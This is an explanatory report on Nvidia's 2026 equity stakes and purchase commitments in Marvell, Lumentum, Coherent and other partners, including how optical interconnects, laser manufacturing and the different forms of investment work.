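# Nvidia's $2 billion investments in Marvell, Lumentum, Coherent and other suppliers in 2026

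## The companies, the parts they make and the forms of investment

In March 2026 Nvidia, the American chip company whose processors run much of the world's AI, bought $2 billion of equity in each of three companies that make parts for AI data centres. On 2 March it invested in Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts. On 31 March it invested in the chip designer Marvell, in a deal the two companies announced together (Marvell, 2026). All three companies trade on American stock exchanges.

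### Nvidia and what it buys

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia developed it for video games, but the design also suits the arithmetic used in AI. Data centre customers now mostly buy whole systems. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 gives the example of Blackwell, a 2024 design that joins 72 GPUs to 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) and cools them with liquid. Nvidia also sells the switches, cables and network adapters that connect the processors, and the software that runs on them.

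Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to 25 January 2026, up 65%, with $193.7 billion of it from data centres. Networking is growing faster than computing. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand* reports that networking revenue more than tripled from a year earlier to $11.0 billion in the last quarter of that year, while computing brought in $51.3 billion. Nvidia's operations generated $102.7 billion of cash over the year, so each $2 billion stake cost about one week of operating cash flow.

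Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly, testing and packaging. A large system also needs lasers and optical modules for connections too long for copper wire. One missing part can hold up a rack of expensive processors. Nvidia tells shareholders that it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply.

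The same annual report, issued shortly before Nvidia became a shareholder in Lumentum and Marvell, lists both companies as competitors in networking products.

### Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent

Like Nvidia, Marvell designs chips but owns no chip factories. Marvell's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), puts revenue at $8.19 billion for the year to 31 January 2026. Data centres accounted for 74% of that, up from 40% two years earlier. Chief executive Matt Murphy told shareholders in Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that about half of the data centre revenue comes from optical interconnect. These products include the digital signal processors (DSPs) that sit inside optical modules and correct signals distorted in transmission. Marvell also sells Ethernet switch chips, which direct traffic around a data centre.

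About another quarter of the data centre revenue comes from custom silicon, mainly custom accelerators (XPUs), which are AI chips that Marvell helps to design, each for one large customer. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* reported that Murphy put the XPU business at $1.5 billion for the year. The customers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership* ranks Marvell and Broadcom as the two dominant firms in custom AI chips. Cloud companies order these chips largely so that they can buy fewer GPUs from Nvidia, which makes Marvell different from the other two investments.

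Marvell had 874 million shares in early March, which made it worth about $80 billion at the price in Nvidia's deal, about $91.84 a share. Marvell (2026) reported net income of $2.67 billion, but this included a $1.8 billion pre-tax gain on the sale of its car networking chip business. Operating income was $1.3 billion. Marvell ended January with $2.6 billion in cash and spent about half of that in February on two acquisitions, Celestial AI (optical links for chips) and XConn (switch chips). Nvidia's $2 billion was therefore a substantial addition to its cash.

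Lumentum, of San Jose, California, makes lasers, optical modules and larger optical assemblies. It sells them for data centres, telecommunications networks, factory equipment and sensors, according to the company profile in Nvidia's (2026) announcement of the deal. Unlike Marvell, it runs its own factories. To produce more lasers, it has to build or buy more manufacturing capacity, and at the time of the deal it was planning a new factory in the United States.

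Coherent, of Saxonburg, Pennsylvania, dates from 1971 and operates in more than 20 countries. It makes a wider range of products than Lumentum: lasers, the materials that go into optical parts, and complete transceivers, the plug-in modules that send and receive light. When Nvidia (2026) announced the investment, Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, spoke of a 20-year relationship between the two companies. Coherent had about 187 million shares, according to a filing by the fund manager FMR summarised in PortfolioSavvy's *FMR LLC* (2026). At the $256.80 Nvidia paid per share, the company was worth roughly $48 billion.

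### How data travels between two GPUs

A large AI model does not fit on one GPU, so operators divide it among many GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. The equipment that connects the GPUs depends mostly on how far apart they are.

When one GPU sends data to another in the same rack, the data travels as very fast changes of voltage, along metal tracks on the first GPU's circuit board and then through a short copper cable to a switch chip elsewhere in the rack. The switch chip reads the destination and forwards the data through another copper cable to the second GPU. The whole path is electrical and uses no lasers. In Nvidia's racks, these cables and switches belong to NVLink, its proprietary high-speed connection between processors. (Nvidia lets other companies' chips join through a programme called NVLink Fusion, and some of its competitors back an open alternative, UALink.)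 Engineers call the network linking these GPUs a "scale-up" network, a term that IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia’s $2 billion investment in Marvell* explains as connecting components within a rack rather than between racks.

Copper cables are cheap and don't need to convert the signal to light. But copper weakens and blurs the signal, especially over longer cables and at higher speeds. A DSP in the cable's plugs can restore the signal. Marvell sells chips for these "active electrical cables", which reach farther than ordinary copper cables but can't span a large hall.

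When the second GPU is in a rack at the far end of the building, the first GPU passes its data to a network adapter, which sends it to a switch. In an optical module plugged into the front of the switch, a DSP encodes the data, a driver chip strengthens the electrical signal, and the signal varies the brightness of a laser beam. The light travels down a glass fibre to a second module, where a detector turns it back into a weak current, an amplifier boosts the current and another DSP corrects errors. The data then continues electrically through a switch and an adapter to the second GPU. In a big cluster the data may cross several switches, and every fibre link between switches needs a module at each end.

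Nvidia makes the GPUs, the adapters and many of the switches on this route. Marvell sells the DSPs, the driver and amplifier chips and some switch chips. Lumentum and Coherent supply lasers and complete modules. Larger clusters need more of all these parts. Yole Group, a research firm cited in Lightwave's *NVIDIA’s $4B investment in Coherent and Lumentum reflects AI scale needs*, expects copper and conventional designs to fall short on bandwidth, delay and energy use as clusters grow. In 2025 Nvidia introduced switches with co-packaged optics (CPO), a design that converts signals to light beside the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $4B in co-packaged optics suppliers Lumentum, Coherent* (2026), those switches still need lasers, which both Lumentum and Coherent make.

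### Shares, warrants and orders

News reports often use the word "investment" for several different arrangements. An invented company, Example Optics, can illustrate the differences. It has 100 million common shares trading at $100 each, which gives it a market value of $10 billion. A large customer wants to put $1 billion into the company.

The simplest form of investment is to buy new common shares. Example Optics issues 10 million shares at $100 each and receives $1 billion in cash, which it never has to repay. The customer then owns 10 million of 110 million shares, or 9.1%. The older shareholders own a smaller fraction of a company that has $1 billion more in the bank, so they neither gain nor lose at the moment of the sale. The customer's stake will be worth $1.5 billion if the share price later rises to $150, or $500 million if it falls to $50. Nvidia bought its Coherent shares this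 way. Coherent's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file after an important event, records the sale of 7,788,161 common shares.

Convertible preferred stock is a class of shares that the holder can exchange for common shares at a set price. Suppose Example Optics sells 1 million preferred shares at $1,000 each, convertible at $100. Each converts into 10 common shares, so the customer can end up with the same 10 million as before. Preferred stock usually also carries some protection, such as a fixed dividend or the right to be repaid before common shareholders if the company fails. These terms could leave the customer better off than a common shareholder if the common shares fell to $50.

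Lumentum and Marvell both sold Nvidia convertible preferred stock, but without that protection. Under the terms in Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the holder receives the same dividends as if it had already converted, shares equally with common shareholders in a liquidation and cannot demand its money back. Lumentum's *Form 8-K* (2026) sets out nearly identical terms, so Nvidia stands to gain or lose almost exactly what a common shareholder would financially. One Lumentum preferred share converts into one common share, while a Marvell preferred share, with a stated value of $1,000, converts into about 10.9.

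The main difference is in control. Nvidia can vote its preferred shares on most matters but not in the election of directors, and it cannot choose to convert them until any waiting period under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has ended. The act requires buyers of large voting stakes to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait before completing the purchase. Under the act, a voting share is one that carries a vote for directors. The preferred shares were probably designed this way so that Nvidia could pay on the day of signing and deal with any antitrust review afterwards.

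A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Example Optics might give its customer a warrant for 10 million shares at $100, valid for five years. The customer pays nothing up front. If the share price rises to $150, the customer can buy shares worth $1.5 billion for $1 billion. If it falls to $50, the customer can let the warrant lapse. Companies often tie warrants to orders, for instance by releasing 2 million of the 10 million shares for every $1 billion of goods the customer buys. The warrant then works as a kind of discount at the expense of the other shareholders, whose stakes are diluted. The three companies' notices of their March share sales mention no warrants issued to Nvidia.

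In a purchase commitment, the customer promises to order goods, say $3 billion of lasers over three years, without buying shares. Example Optics has to make the lasers before it earns the money, and if they cost $2 billion to make, its gross profit is $1 billion, before research, overheads and tax. The company can borrow and build with more confidence because it knows it has a buyer. A customer may also ask for capacity rights, a claim on part of a factory's future output.

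In the Lumentum and Coherent deals, Nvidia bought equity and also committed to buying products. Its announcements describe "multibillion" purchase commitments and capacity rights, with the $2 billion investments "in addition". SiliconANGLE reported that the $2 billion included the purchase commitment, which makes the deals look much smaller than they were. The Marvell announcement mentions no purchase commitment.

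### What a share price shows on the day of a deal

A share can rise after a deal just because the whole market rose. The usual first correction is the market-adjusted return, which is the percentage change in the share's price minus the percentage change in a market index over the same period. SentiSense's *Nvidia Invests $2B in Marvell for AI Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) reports that on 31 March Marvell rose 12.8% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 2.9%. Marvell's market-adjusted return was therefore 9.9 percentage points. Nvidia gained 5.6% that day, or 2.7 points after the adjustment.

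The correction is rough because it assumes that every share normally moves in step with the index, and chip shares tend to swing more widely. If Marvell typically moves twice as far as the S&P 500, the market's rise would account for 5.8 points of its gain that day, leaving only 7 for the deal and any other news. Comparing Marvell with an index of chip companies would give another figure.

Even a well-measured jump in share price is weak evidence of lasting value. Marvell's rise added almost $10 billion to its market value, about five times what Nvidia paid. Nvidia's cash doesn't explain the increase, because Marvell gave up shares of similar value in exchange. Investors were anticipating new customers, future orders and perhaps more deals. Some may have bought only because they expected other people to want any stock linked to Nvidia. The companies also announced the investment and the technical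 partnership together, so the price change doesn't show how much each contributed.

Economists use announcement-day returns because prices react quickly and a short window excludes most unrelated news. These returns are a fair measure of how much investors changed their minds that day. Later orders and profits determine whether investors were right. Over months, the share price also reflects other events affecting the company and its industry.

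## Nvidia's other equity stakes from September 2025 to March 2026

Before it invested in Lumentum and Coherent, Nvidia had agreed to invest $10 billion in four other listed companies in little more than four months: the chipmaker Intel, the Finnish network equipment maker Nokia, the software company Synopsys and the cloud company CoreWeave. A fifth, the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius, followed on 11 March 2026, after the Lumentum and Coherent deals and before the Marvell one.

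| Company | Announced | Amount | Price per share | What Nvidia bought | Agreement announced with the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 18 September 2025 | $5 billion | $23.28 | 214,776,632 new common shares | Joint development of PC and data centre chips |
| Nokia | 28 October 2025 | $1 billion | $6.01 | 166,389,351 new shares | Mobile network software for Nvidia's processors; work on data centre networking |
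| Synopsys | 1 December 2025 | $2 billion | $414.79 | 4,821,717 common shares | Multi-year partnership on engineering software that runs on GPUs |
| CoreWeave | 26 January 2026 | $2 billion | $87.20 | 22,935,780 new Class A shares | More than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, with Nvidia systems |
| Nebius | 11 March 2026 | $2 billion | About $94.94 | Pre-funded warrants for 21,065,936 Class A shares | More than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030 |

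Nvidia's filings show no other large purchase of American-traded shares in these months. Big investors in the United States must list most such holdings every quarter on Form 13F. For 31 March 2026, Arkolith's *Nvidia Corp 13F holdings* lists the five companies in the table, Coherent, and a $10.4 million holding in the biotechnology company Generate Biomedicines.

But the form leaves out Nvidia's preferred stock in Lumentum and Marvell. It also leaves out the Nebius warrants, so Nebius appears at only $123.5 million, the value of about 1.2 million ordinary shares that Nvidia already owned. Barchart pointed out that a reader of the form would think Nvidia had favoured CoreWeave over Nebius, when it had put $2 billion into each during the quarter.

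### Design partners: Intel, Nokia and Synopsys

The Intel deal was the largest and the most surprising, since Intel had long been a rival. Reuters' *Nvidia takes $5 billion stake in Intel under September agreement* (2025) describes the money as a financial lifeline for Intel after years of missteps and costly factory expansion. The two companies planned several generations of PC and data centre products that combine custom Intel CPUs with Nvidia's technology.

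The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Poised To Take 4% Equity Stake In Intel With $5B Investment* compares Nvidia's price of $23.28 a share with Intel's last close of $24.90 and the $20.47 that the US government had paid a month earlier for nearly 10% of the company. Nvidia paid 6.5% less than the market price but more than the government had. Fortune (2025) reported that Intel's shares jumped 30% in premarket trading on the day of the announcement.

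Nvidia then had to wait more than three months to complete the purchase. The companies signed on 15 September, and IBS Electronics' *NVIDIA Closes $5B Intel Stock Purchase Under September Deal* (2026) gives the closing date as 26 December, after US antitrust agencies cleared the deal. The price stayed at $23.28 a share while Intel's stock rose. edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP* values the stake at $7.93 billion on 31 December, so Nvidia had a paper gain of almost $3 billion five days after it paid. Intel didn't receive the cash until the deal closed, a delay that the preferred stock in the Lumentum and Marvell deals avoided.

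Nokia (2025) announced its share issue together with a partnership on AI-RAN, which brings AI into the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones. Capital Brief reported that Nokia would adapt its 5G and 6G software to run on Nvidia's architecture. The companies also agreed to explore using Nokia's data centre switches and optical technology in Nvidia's future systems, which would make Nokia a supplier as well. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia pays $1 billion for a stake in Nokia* (2025), the partnership is nonexclusive, and Nvidia's holding of only 2.9% made it Nokia's second-largest shareholder.

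Synopsys sells software for designing and testing chips before they are manufactured. Nvidia's engineers use it, as TechSpot notes, so Synopsys was already a supplier. Under the December agreement, Synopsys (2025) also plans to use Nvidia's GPUs to speed up its design and simulation programs, which have traditionally run on CPUs. Synopsys's customers will have a reason to buy or rent these GPUs if the programs run much faster on them.

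Nvidia and Synopsys signed and closed their $2 billion deal on the same day, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Synopsys in $2 Billion Private Placement and Strategic Partnership With NVIDIA* (2025). Nvidia received about 2.6% of Synopsys, according to Particle.news. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said there was "no intention or commitment" to spend the $2 billion on Nvidia GPUs, according to LexisNexis. He added that Synopsys would be happy to do similar work with AMD or Intel.

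### Customers: CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave and Nebius buy Nvidia's systems, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The industry calls such companies "neoclouds" to set them apart from the older and much larger cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

By January 2026, Nvidia was already CoreWeave's third-largest shareholder, with 6.3%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). It had also made a $6.3 billion commitment to buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell through April 2032, as Particle.news' *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Speed AI Data-Center Expansion* reports. The new purchase raised Nvidia's holding from 24.3 million shares to 47.2 million. If the 6.3% refers to those 24.3 million shares, the stake rose to between 11% and 12%, the largest percentage stake in the table that can be estimated from the figures.

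CoreWeave agreed to adopt several generations of Nvidia products early, including the Rubin platform and Vera CPUs (CoreWeave, 2026). The companies also plan to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings faster, though the announcement doesn't specify how. Nvidia has done something similar for other companies by guaranteeing their leases, so landlords can rely on Nvidia's credit. It guaranteed up to $3.5 billion this way in fiscal 2026 and received warrants in exchange. If a tenant defaults and its deposits don't cover the loss, Nvidia can take over the lease or sublet the building.

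Nebius emerged from the break-up of the Russian internet company Yandex after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its 5-gigawatt target matches CoreWeave's and would be enough to power about 3.8 million homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026).

Nvidia invested $2 billion in Nebius through pre-funded warrants, which, unlike ordinary warrants, require almost all the money at the start. The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) gives the remaining exercise price as $0.0001 a share, so Nvidia can turn the warrants into 21 million shares for about $2,100. Nvidia bears nearly the same financial risk as a shareholder from the first day, but it doesn't own the shares until it exercises the warrants. It also agreed not to sell for six months.

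### Where the money goes

Of the five companies, Intel, Nokia and Synopsys mainly design products with Nvidia, while CoreWeave and Nebius mainly buy its chips. Lumentum and Coherent, which Nvidia added to its investments in March, mainly supply it with parts. These groups overlap, since Synopsys also supplies software and Marvell is both a supplier and a competitor, but they show where an investment is likely to end up.

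Money that Nvidia invests in a customer can come back as chip orders. Suppose Nvidia buys $2 billion of new shares in a cloud company. With this added equity, the company borrows another $6 billion from banks for data centres. It spends half of the combined $8 billion on Nvidia systems, giving Nvidia $4 billion in revenue, twice what it invested. At Nvidia's fiscal 2026 gross margin of 71%, about $2.8 billion of that is gross profit. Nvidia also still owns the shares, which count as an asset, so the $2 billion doesn't reduce its profit unless they lose value.

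If the cloud company finds enough tenants, the new data centres can earn enough to pay off the loans, and Nvidia has sold chips sooner than a poorer customer could have ordered them. If it doesn't, Nvidia has already reported those sales, but the same shortage of tenants lowers the value of its shares in the cloud company and may prevent the next chip order.

A supplier that receives $2 billion from Nvidia, such as a laser maker, spends it on builders and equipment makers, so none of it counts as revenue for Nvidia. When the new factory opens, Nvidia pays again for the lasers. The investment helps Nvidia only if it would otherwise have lacked parts for systems that customers wanted to buy. The main danger is spare capacity, because a fall in demand could leave Nvidia with orders it no longer needs and shares worth less than it paid. The orders are a much larger exposure than the shares, since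 Nvidia had $119 billion of manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments on 26 April 2026.

Nvidia's investments in design partners are less directly tied to its current sales. Intel can spend Nvidia's money on factories, wages or debts, and any benefit to Nvidia depends on joint products that take years to develop. Synopsys buys some GPUs, but it is valuable to Nvidia mainly because its software could lead other companies to use them.

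A financing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most direct example of Nvidia investing in a customer, because the money was meant to pay for Nvidia's own products. Fortune (2026) cites an earlier report that Nvidia had put as much as $2 billion into xAI in 2025 through this financing, which included a separate company set up to buy Nvidia's processors.

The CoreWeave deal is less direct. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) calls it an example of circular financing, in which a seller funds a buyer that then spends the money on the seller's products. CoreWeave disputed this, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the money would go to research, staff and data centre costs, not to Nvidia hardware. This may well be true of the $2 billion itself, but using it for salaries and buildings frees other cash for GPUs, and the two companies announced the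 investment as part of a plan to fill data centres with Nvidia's systems.

### Common terms and later sales

In all five deals, Nvidia bought directly from the company, not from an existing shareholder. Four of the companies used private placements, which are sales to a chosen investor without a public offering, and Nokia used a directed share issue, which is similar. Each company announced a commercial or technical partnership on the same day as its deal.

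Nvidia seems to have decided how much to invest in each company, not what percentage to own. It invested round sums for uneven numbers of shares, and $2 billion bought about 2.6% of Synopsys but between 5% and 6% of CoreWeave. This suggests that Nvidia wasn't seeking control, and none of the stakes is close to a majority. Nokia and Synopsys can also still work with Nvidia's competitors.

The deals differ more in the commitments Nvidia made alongside its share purchases. Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, and it committed to buying products from the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent. These commitments reduce the companies' risk of building too much, but the one to CoreWeave protects a GPU customer, while those to the laser makers protect Nvidia's supply of parts.

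Investors welcomed all five announcements. Nebius was up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of its deal, which made the shares behind Nvidia's warrants worth about $2.33 billion. Synopsys rose nearly 5%, CoreWeave gained almost 10% before trading opened, and Nokia reached its highest price in almost a decade. These figures come from different times of day and are not adjusted for market movements, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the deals. Still, given these gains, an investor had good reason by March 2026 to expect a jump in the shares of the next company Nvidia chose.

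The stakes in listed companies were the smaller part of Nvidia's investments. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports that it spent $17.5 billion on private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to 25 January 2026. It spent another $18.6 billion on them in the following three months. Nvidia had also announced an investment in the AI company Anthropic and a plan to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI.

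Nvidia has since sold some of the listed shares. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) reports that Nvidia held 53.7 million fewer Intel shares at the end of September 2026 than three months earlier, a 25% cut. HoldingsIntel shows that Nvidia also sold about a tenth of its Synopsys shares in that quarter, and that its Nokia holding had fallen to 72.9 million shares, less than half of what it bought. Its holdings in CoreWeave, Nebius and Coherent did not change over the quarter.

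Nvidia reduced its stakes in all three design partners and kept its listed shares in the two customers and in Coherent. Profit-taking could explain the Intel sale, since the stake Nvidia bought for $5 billion was worth about $30 billion by the end of June. It is a weaker explanation for Synopsys, whose shares ended September only slightly above the price Nvidia had paid.

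## The Lumentum and Coherent investments of 2 March 2026

Lumentum and Coherent sold Nvidia different kinds of shares, and the parts they supply to it only partly overlap, though news reports often treat the two deals as a single $4 billion investment.

### Terms of the share purchases

Lumentum sold Nvidia 2,876,415 convertible preferred shares at $695.31 each, according to Lumentum's Form 8-K. Coherent sold Nvidia 7,788,161 common shares at $256.80 each. Both sales closed on the day of signing.

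Nvidia's preferred shares in Lumentum convert one for one into common shares. Lumentum's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 71.7 million common shares on 28 March. If converted, Nvidia's shares would bring the total to 74.6 million and give it a 3.9% stake. Coherent had 187,481,852 shares on 2 February (Coherent, 2026). Nvidia's purchase raised the total to about 195.3 million and gave it a 4.0% stake.

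| | Lumentum | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia bought | 2,876,415 convertible preferred shares | 7,788,161 common shares |
| Price per share | $695.31 | $256.80 |
| Stake after the deal | About 3.9% | About 4.0% |
| Vote for directors | Only after conversion | Yes |
| Purchase commitment | "Multibillion" | "Multibillion-dollar" |
| Capacity rights | Advanced laser components | Advanced laser and optical networking products |

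Nvidia's stake in Lumentum fell to about 3.6% in April because Lumentum issued 5.7 million shares to holders of its convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If all the shares that Lumentum's bonds and staff awards could have turned into are counted, Nvidia's stake was about 3% in March.

Nvidia bought its Coherent shares at a 0.8% discount to the previous closing price of $258.93 (Weiss Ratings, *Coherent Corp. (COHR) Up 13.6%*), compared with a 6.5% discount on its Intel shares. It probably paid close to the market price for Lumentum too. *NVIDIA Strategic Investments in Optical Interconnects*, by the analyst firm NAND Research, put Lumentum's market value at about $50 billion in early March, or roughly $700 a share.

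If Nvidia sells its preferred shares to an unrelated buyer, they convert to common shares just before the sale closes, and the buyer can vote for directors, which Nvidia could not do with the preferred shares. Any shares still unsold two business days after converting turn back into preferred shares. The antitrust waiting period applies only when Nvidia converts shares to keep them, so it could sell before the period ended.

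Lumentum can't weaken the rights of Nvidia's preferred shares without the consent of a majority of the preferred holders, and Nvidia is the only one. If Lumentum splits its stock, the conversion ratio changes in proportion. If another company takes over Lumentum, each preferred share becomes convertible into whatever a common shareholder receives. This clause became relevant in November, when Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum.

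Lumentum published these terms in full but did not attach the purchase agreement to its March notice or its next quarterly report. Such agreements often set a minimum holding period or limit further share purchases. The published terms mention, but do not describe, a clause of the agreement that can change the conversion ratio.

### The orders and capacity rights

Nvidia described its orders much less precisely than its share purchases, giving no total, prices or delivery dates for either company. Taken literally, "multibillion" means at least $2 billion in orders from each company, which would bring the two deals to at least $8 billion including the shares.

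An order of that size would matter more to Lumentum than to Coherent. NAND Research puts Lumentum's revenue at $2.1 billion over the twelve months before the deal and Coherent's at $6.3 billion, so $2 billion of orders was about a year's sales for Lumentum and a third of a year's for Coherent. But Nvidia was already a customer of both, and some of the committed orders may replace purchases it would have made anyway.

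The orders don't seem to have brought Lumentum much cash in advance. On 28 March it had only $9.5 million of deferred revenue and customer deposits, most of it from an unrelated acquisition. By then it had received the full $2 billion for its shares. That was most of the $3.2 billion it held in cash and short-term investments, and seven times what it had spent on buildings and equipment in the previous nine months.

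Lumentum told shareholders in May that demand was outpacing supply and that it had to decide how to allocate its products among customers. In a shortage, a customer with capacity rights is in a stronger position than one that has only placed an order, because it has a contractual claim on part of the output. The size of that advantage depends on terms that neither company published, such as whether Nvidia must pay for capacity it doesn't use.

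For the suppliers, the promise of orders reduces the risk of being left with underused factories, as Lumentum was a few years earlier. During a shortage of parts, its customers built up large stocks. When the shortage eased, they used up those stocks instead of ordering more, and Lumentum had idle capacity and lower profit margins through its 2024 fiscal year. That experience gives Lumentum good reason to expand slowly unless a large customer shares the risk.

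Both agreements are nonexclusive, so Lumentum and Coherent can sell the same kinds of parts to Nvidia's competitors. Some of the capacity Nvidia helps finance may therefore serve those competitors.

### Why faster links outgrow copper

An electrical signal loses a roughly fixed fraction of its power in every metre of cable. If a tenth of the power survives one metre, a hundredth survives two and a thousandth survives three. The loss also grows with speed. A faster link changes its voltage more often, which pushes the current into a thin layer at the surface of the wire, where it meets more resistance. The insulation also absorbs more energy. The highest frequencies fade most, so sharp pulses spread out and overlap with their neighbours.

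The circuits that restore the signal use more electricity as distance and speed increase. At the speeds in Nvidia's current racks, a plain copper cable can carry a signal only a couple of metres.

NAND Research estimates that cables and transceivers can account for half the cost of an AI cluster's network and more than half of its power use. The transceivers include the optical modules that replace copper over longer distances, which are themselves expensive and use a lot of power, so the estimate is only partly an argument against copper.

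Part of the problem is that plug-in modules sit at the front edge of the switch, so data has to cross some tens of centimetres of circuit board between the switch chip and the module. At high speeds, even this short stretch of copper distorts the signal, and the module needs a DSP to repair it before the laser light can carry it. A large switch holds dozens of modules, each with its own DSP and lasers.

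Co-packaged optics removes most of that stretch, because the optical chips sit on the same base as the switch chip. The signal arrives clean enough that the optical parts don't need the module's DSP. SiliconANGLE notes that operators also have fewer separate devices to buy. But a fault in the optical parts may mean replacing much more of the switch, whereas a technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in a minute.

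Nvidia's co-packaged switches connect racks to one another. Nvidia still used copper inside racks in early 2026, though NAND Research expects optical links to spread to the GPUs. One reason is that optical connections can carry more data than copper ones per millimetre of a chip package's edge, where connections leave the package. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area available for computing but only doubles the edge, so each millimetre of edge has to carry twice as much data if communication is to keep pace with computing.

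### Why co-packaged optics needs separate lasers

The optical chips beside the switch are made largely of silicon, which can guide light and vary its brightness but is very bad at producing it. When an electron in silicon loses energy, the energy nearly always turns into heat. In indium phosphide (InP) and related materials, much of it can come out as light, at wavelengths that pass through glass fibre with little loss. The switch therefore still needs a small number of laser chips made from these materials.

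Nvidia's design keeps the lasers in separate modules, away from the switch chip, where a technician can replace them. A large switch chip runs hot, and heat weakens semiconductor lasers and shortens their lives. If the lasers sat beside the chip, one dead laser could also disable part of an expensive package. A fibre carries the lasers' light to the optical chips beside the switch chip, which vary its brightness to encode the data.

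Fast plug-in modules commonly use electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), which combine a laser with a tiny shutter that encodes the data. A laser for co-packaged optics can shine steadily because the silicon does the encoding, but it has to be much brighter. If one laser supplies eight data channels and half its light is lost on the way, it must emit sixteen times as much light as a single channel needs. A laser that bright produces more heat, and it still has to hold its wavelength and last for years.

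SiliconANGLE describes Lumentum as one of the world's top suppliers of laser modules for co-packaged optics. Its modules emit light at a wavelength of 1,311 nanometres and include a temperature control system. Coherent had also recently introduced a laser for co-packaged optics. The market was still young, and in its August results Lumentum (2026) mentioned an "initial order" for complete external laser modules.

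### Why indium phosphide capacity takes years to add

TechInsights' *Is Indium Phosphide the Semiconductor of the Future?* (2026) describes indium phosphide (InP), now critical to AI data centres, as a niche material for decades. Its production is therefore small. InP wafers break easily and have usually measured 2 to 4 inches across, compared with the 12-inch wafers that silicon chipmakers use.

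A laser factory grows a stack of very thin crystal layers on each wafer, and their thickness and composition must be nearly exact. It then etches the laser structures, cuts the wafer into chips, coats the ends of the chips and tests them. New equipment takes months to deliver and longer to tune. Before customers put lasers from a new production line into switches, they also want proof that the lasers will last. Coherent's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists failure to qualify manufacturing lines for volume production among the risks to its business.

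Larger wafers help because many manufacturing steps process a whole wafer at once. A 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch one and could hold about four times as many lasers. But a manufacturer that changes wafer size has to replace or adapt much of its equipment, and usually loses more chips to defects until the new process is stable.

About four weeks after the Nvidia deal, Lumentum announced that it had bought a working semiconductor plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, from the chipmaker Qorvo. The plant came with an experienced workforce. Even with these advantages, Lumentum expected production to ramp up only in mid-2028, more than two years after Nvidia's investment. Building a new plant would presumably take longer.

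A two-year wait is long for Nvidia, which releases new systems about once a year. If Nvidia discovered a laser shortage in 2028, a factory it financed then could not relieve the shortage that year. This is probably the best reason to invest well before the parts run out.

### What the two companies agreed to build

Lumentum announced a new factory at the same time as the investment, but only later named Greensboro as its location. The plant covers 240,000 square feet (22,300 square metres) and will make steady-beam and ultra-high-power lasers on 6-inch InP wafers. Lumentum planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it over several years and to create or preserve more than 400 jobs.

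*Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at major new US fab* (2026) gives the building's reported price as $18 million, less than 1% of what Nvidia had just invested. Based on Lumentum's description, the factory should cost well under $2 billion even with equipment, so much of Nvidia's money could go to other uses. The company named research and operations among them. The cash also helped Lumentum with its debts. By the end of April, bondholders had asked to convert bonds with a face value of about $500 million, which Lumentum had to repay in cash.

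Nvidia will be a customer of the Greensboro plant, and one of its executives attended the ribbon-cutting, according to Converge Digest's *Lumentum Expands U.S. Photonics Manufacturing with North Carolina Facility*. Debora Shoquist, Nvidia's head of operations, said the factory would strengthen "supply continuity". Lumentum also plans to supply other large AI companies from the plant, for links between and within racks.

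Coherent said the money would support research, future capacity and operations as it expanded manufacturing in the United States, but the March announcement named no site, budget or completion date. Its annual report lists production and research operations in California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas, so it could expand at existing sites.

Both companies do most of their manufacturing abroad. Only $130 million of Lumentum's $964 million in property and equipment was in the United States in late March, compared with $328 million in Thailand and $206 million in Japan. Coherent had about 51,500 employees in June, of whom 3,700 worked in the Americas and 44,600 in the Asia-Pacific region. More American production would make Nvidia's supply less vulnerable to tariffs or a conflict in Asia, but even with the new plants, most of the work will stay abroad in the near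 term.

### Why Nvidia chose two suppliers

Lumentum and Coherent compete, but they don't supply Nvidia with identical parts. *Nvidia backs Lumentum and Coherent with $4BN cash investment* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches use Lumentum's lasers and Coherent's silicon photonics chips, which handle the light. A shortage of either part could delay the switches. Two weeks before the investments, Nvidia announced that Meta had adopted the Spectrum-X product line across its infrastructure.

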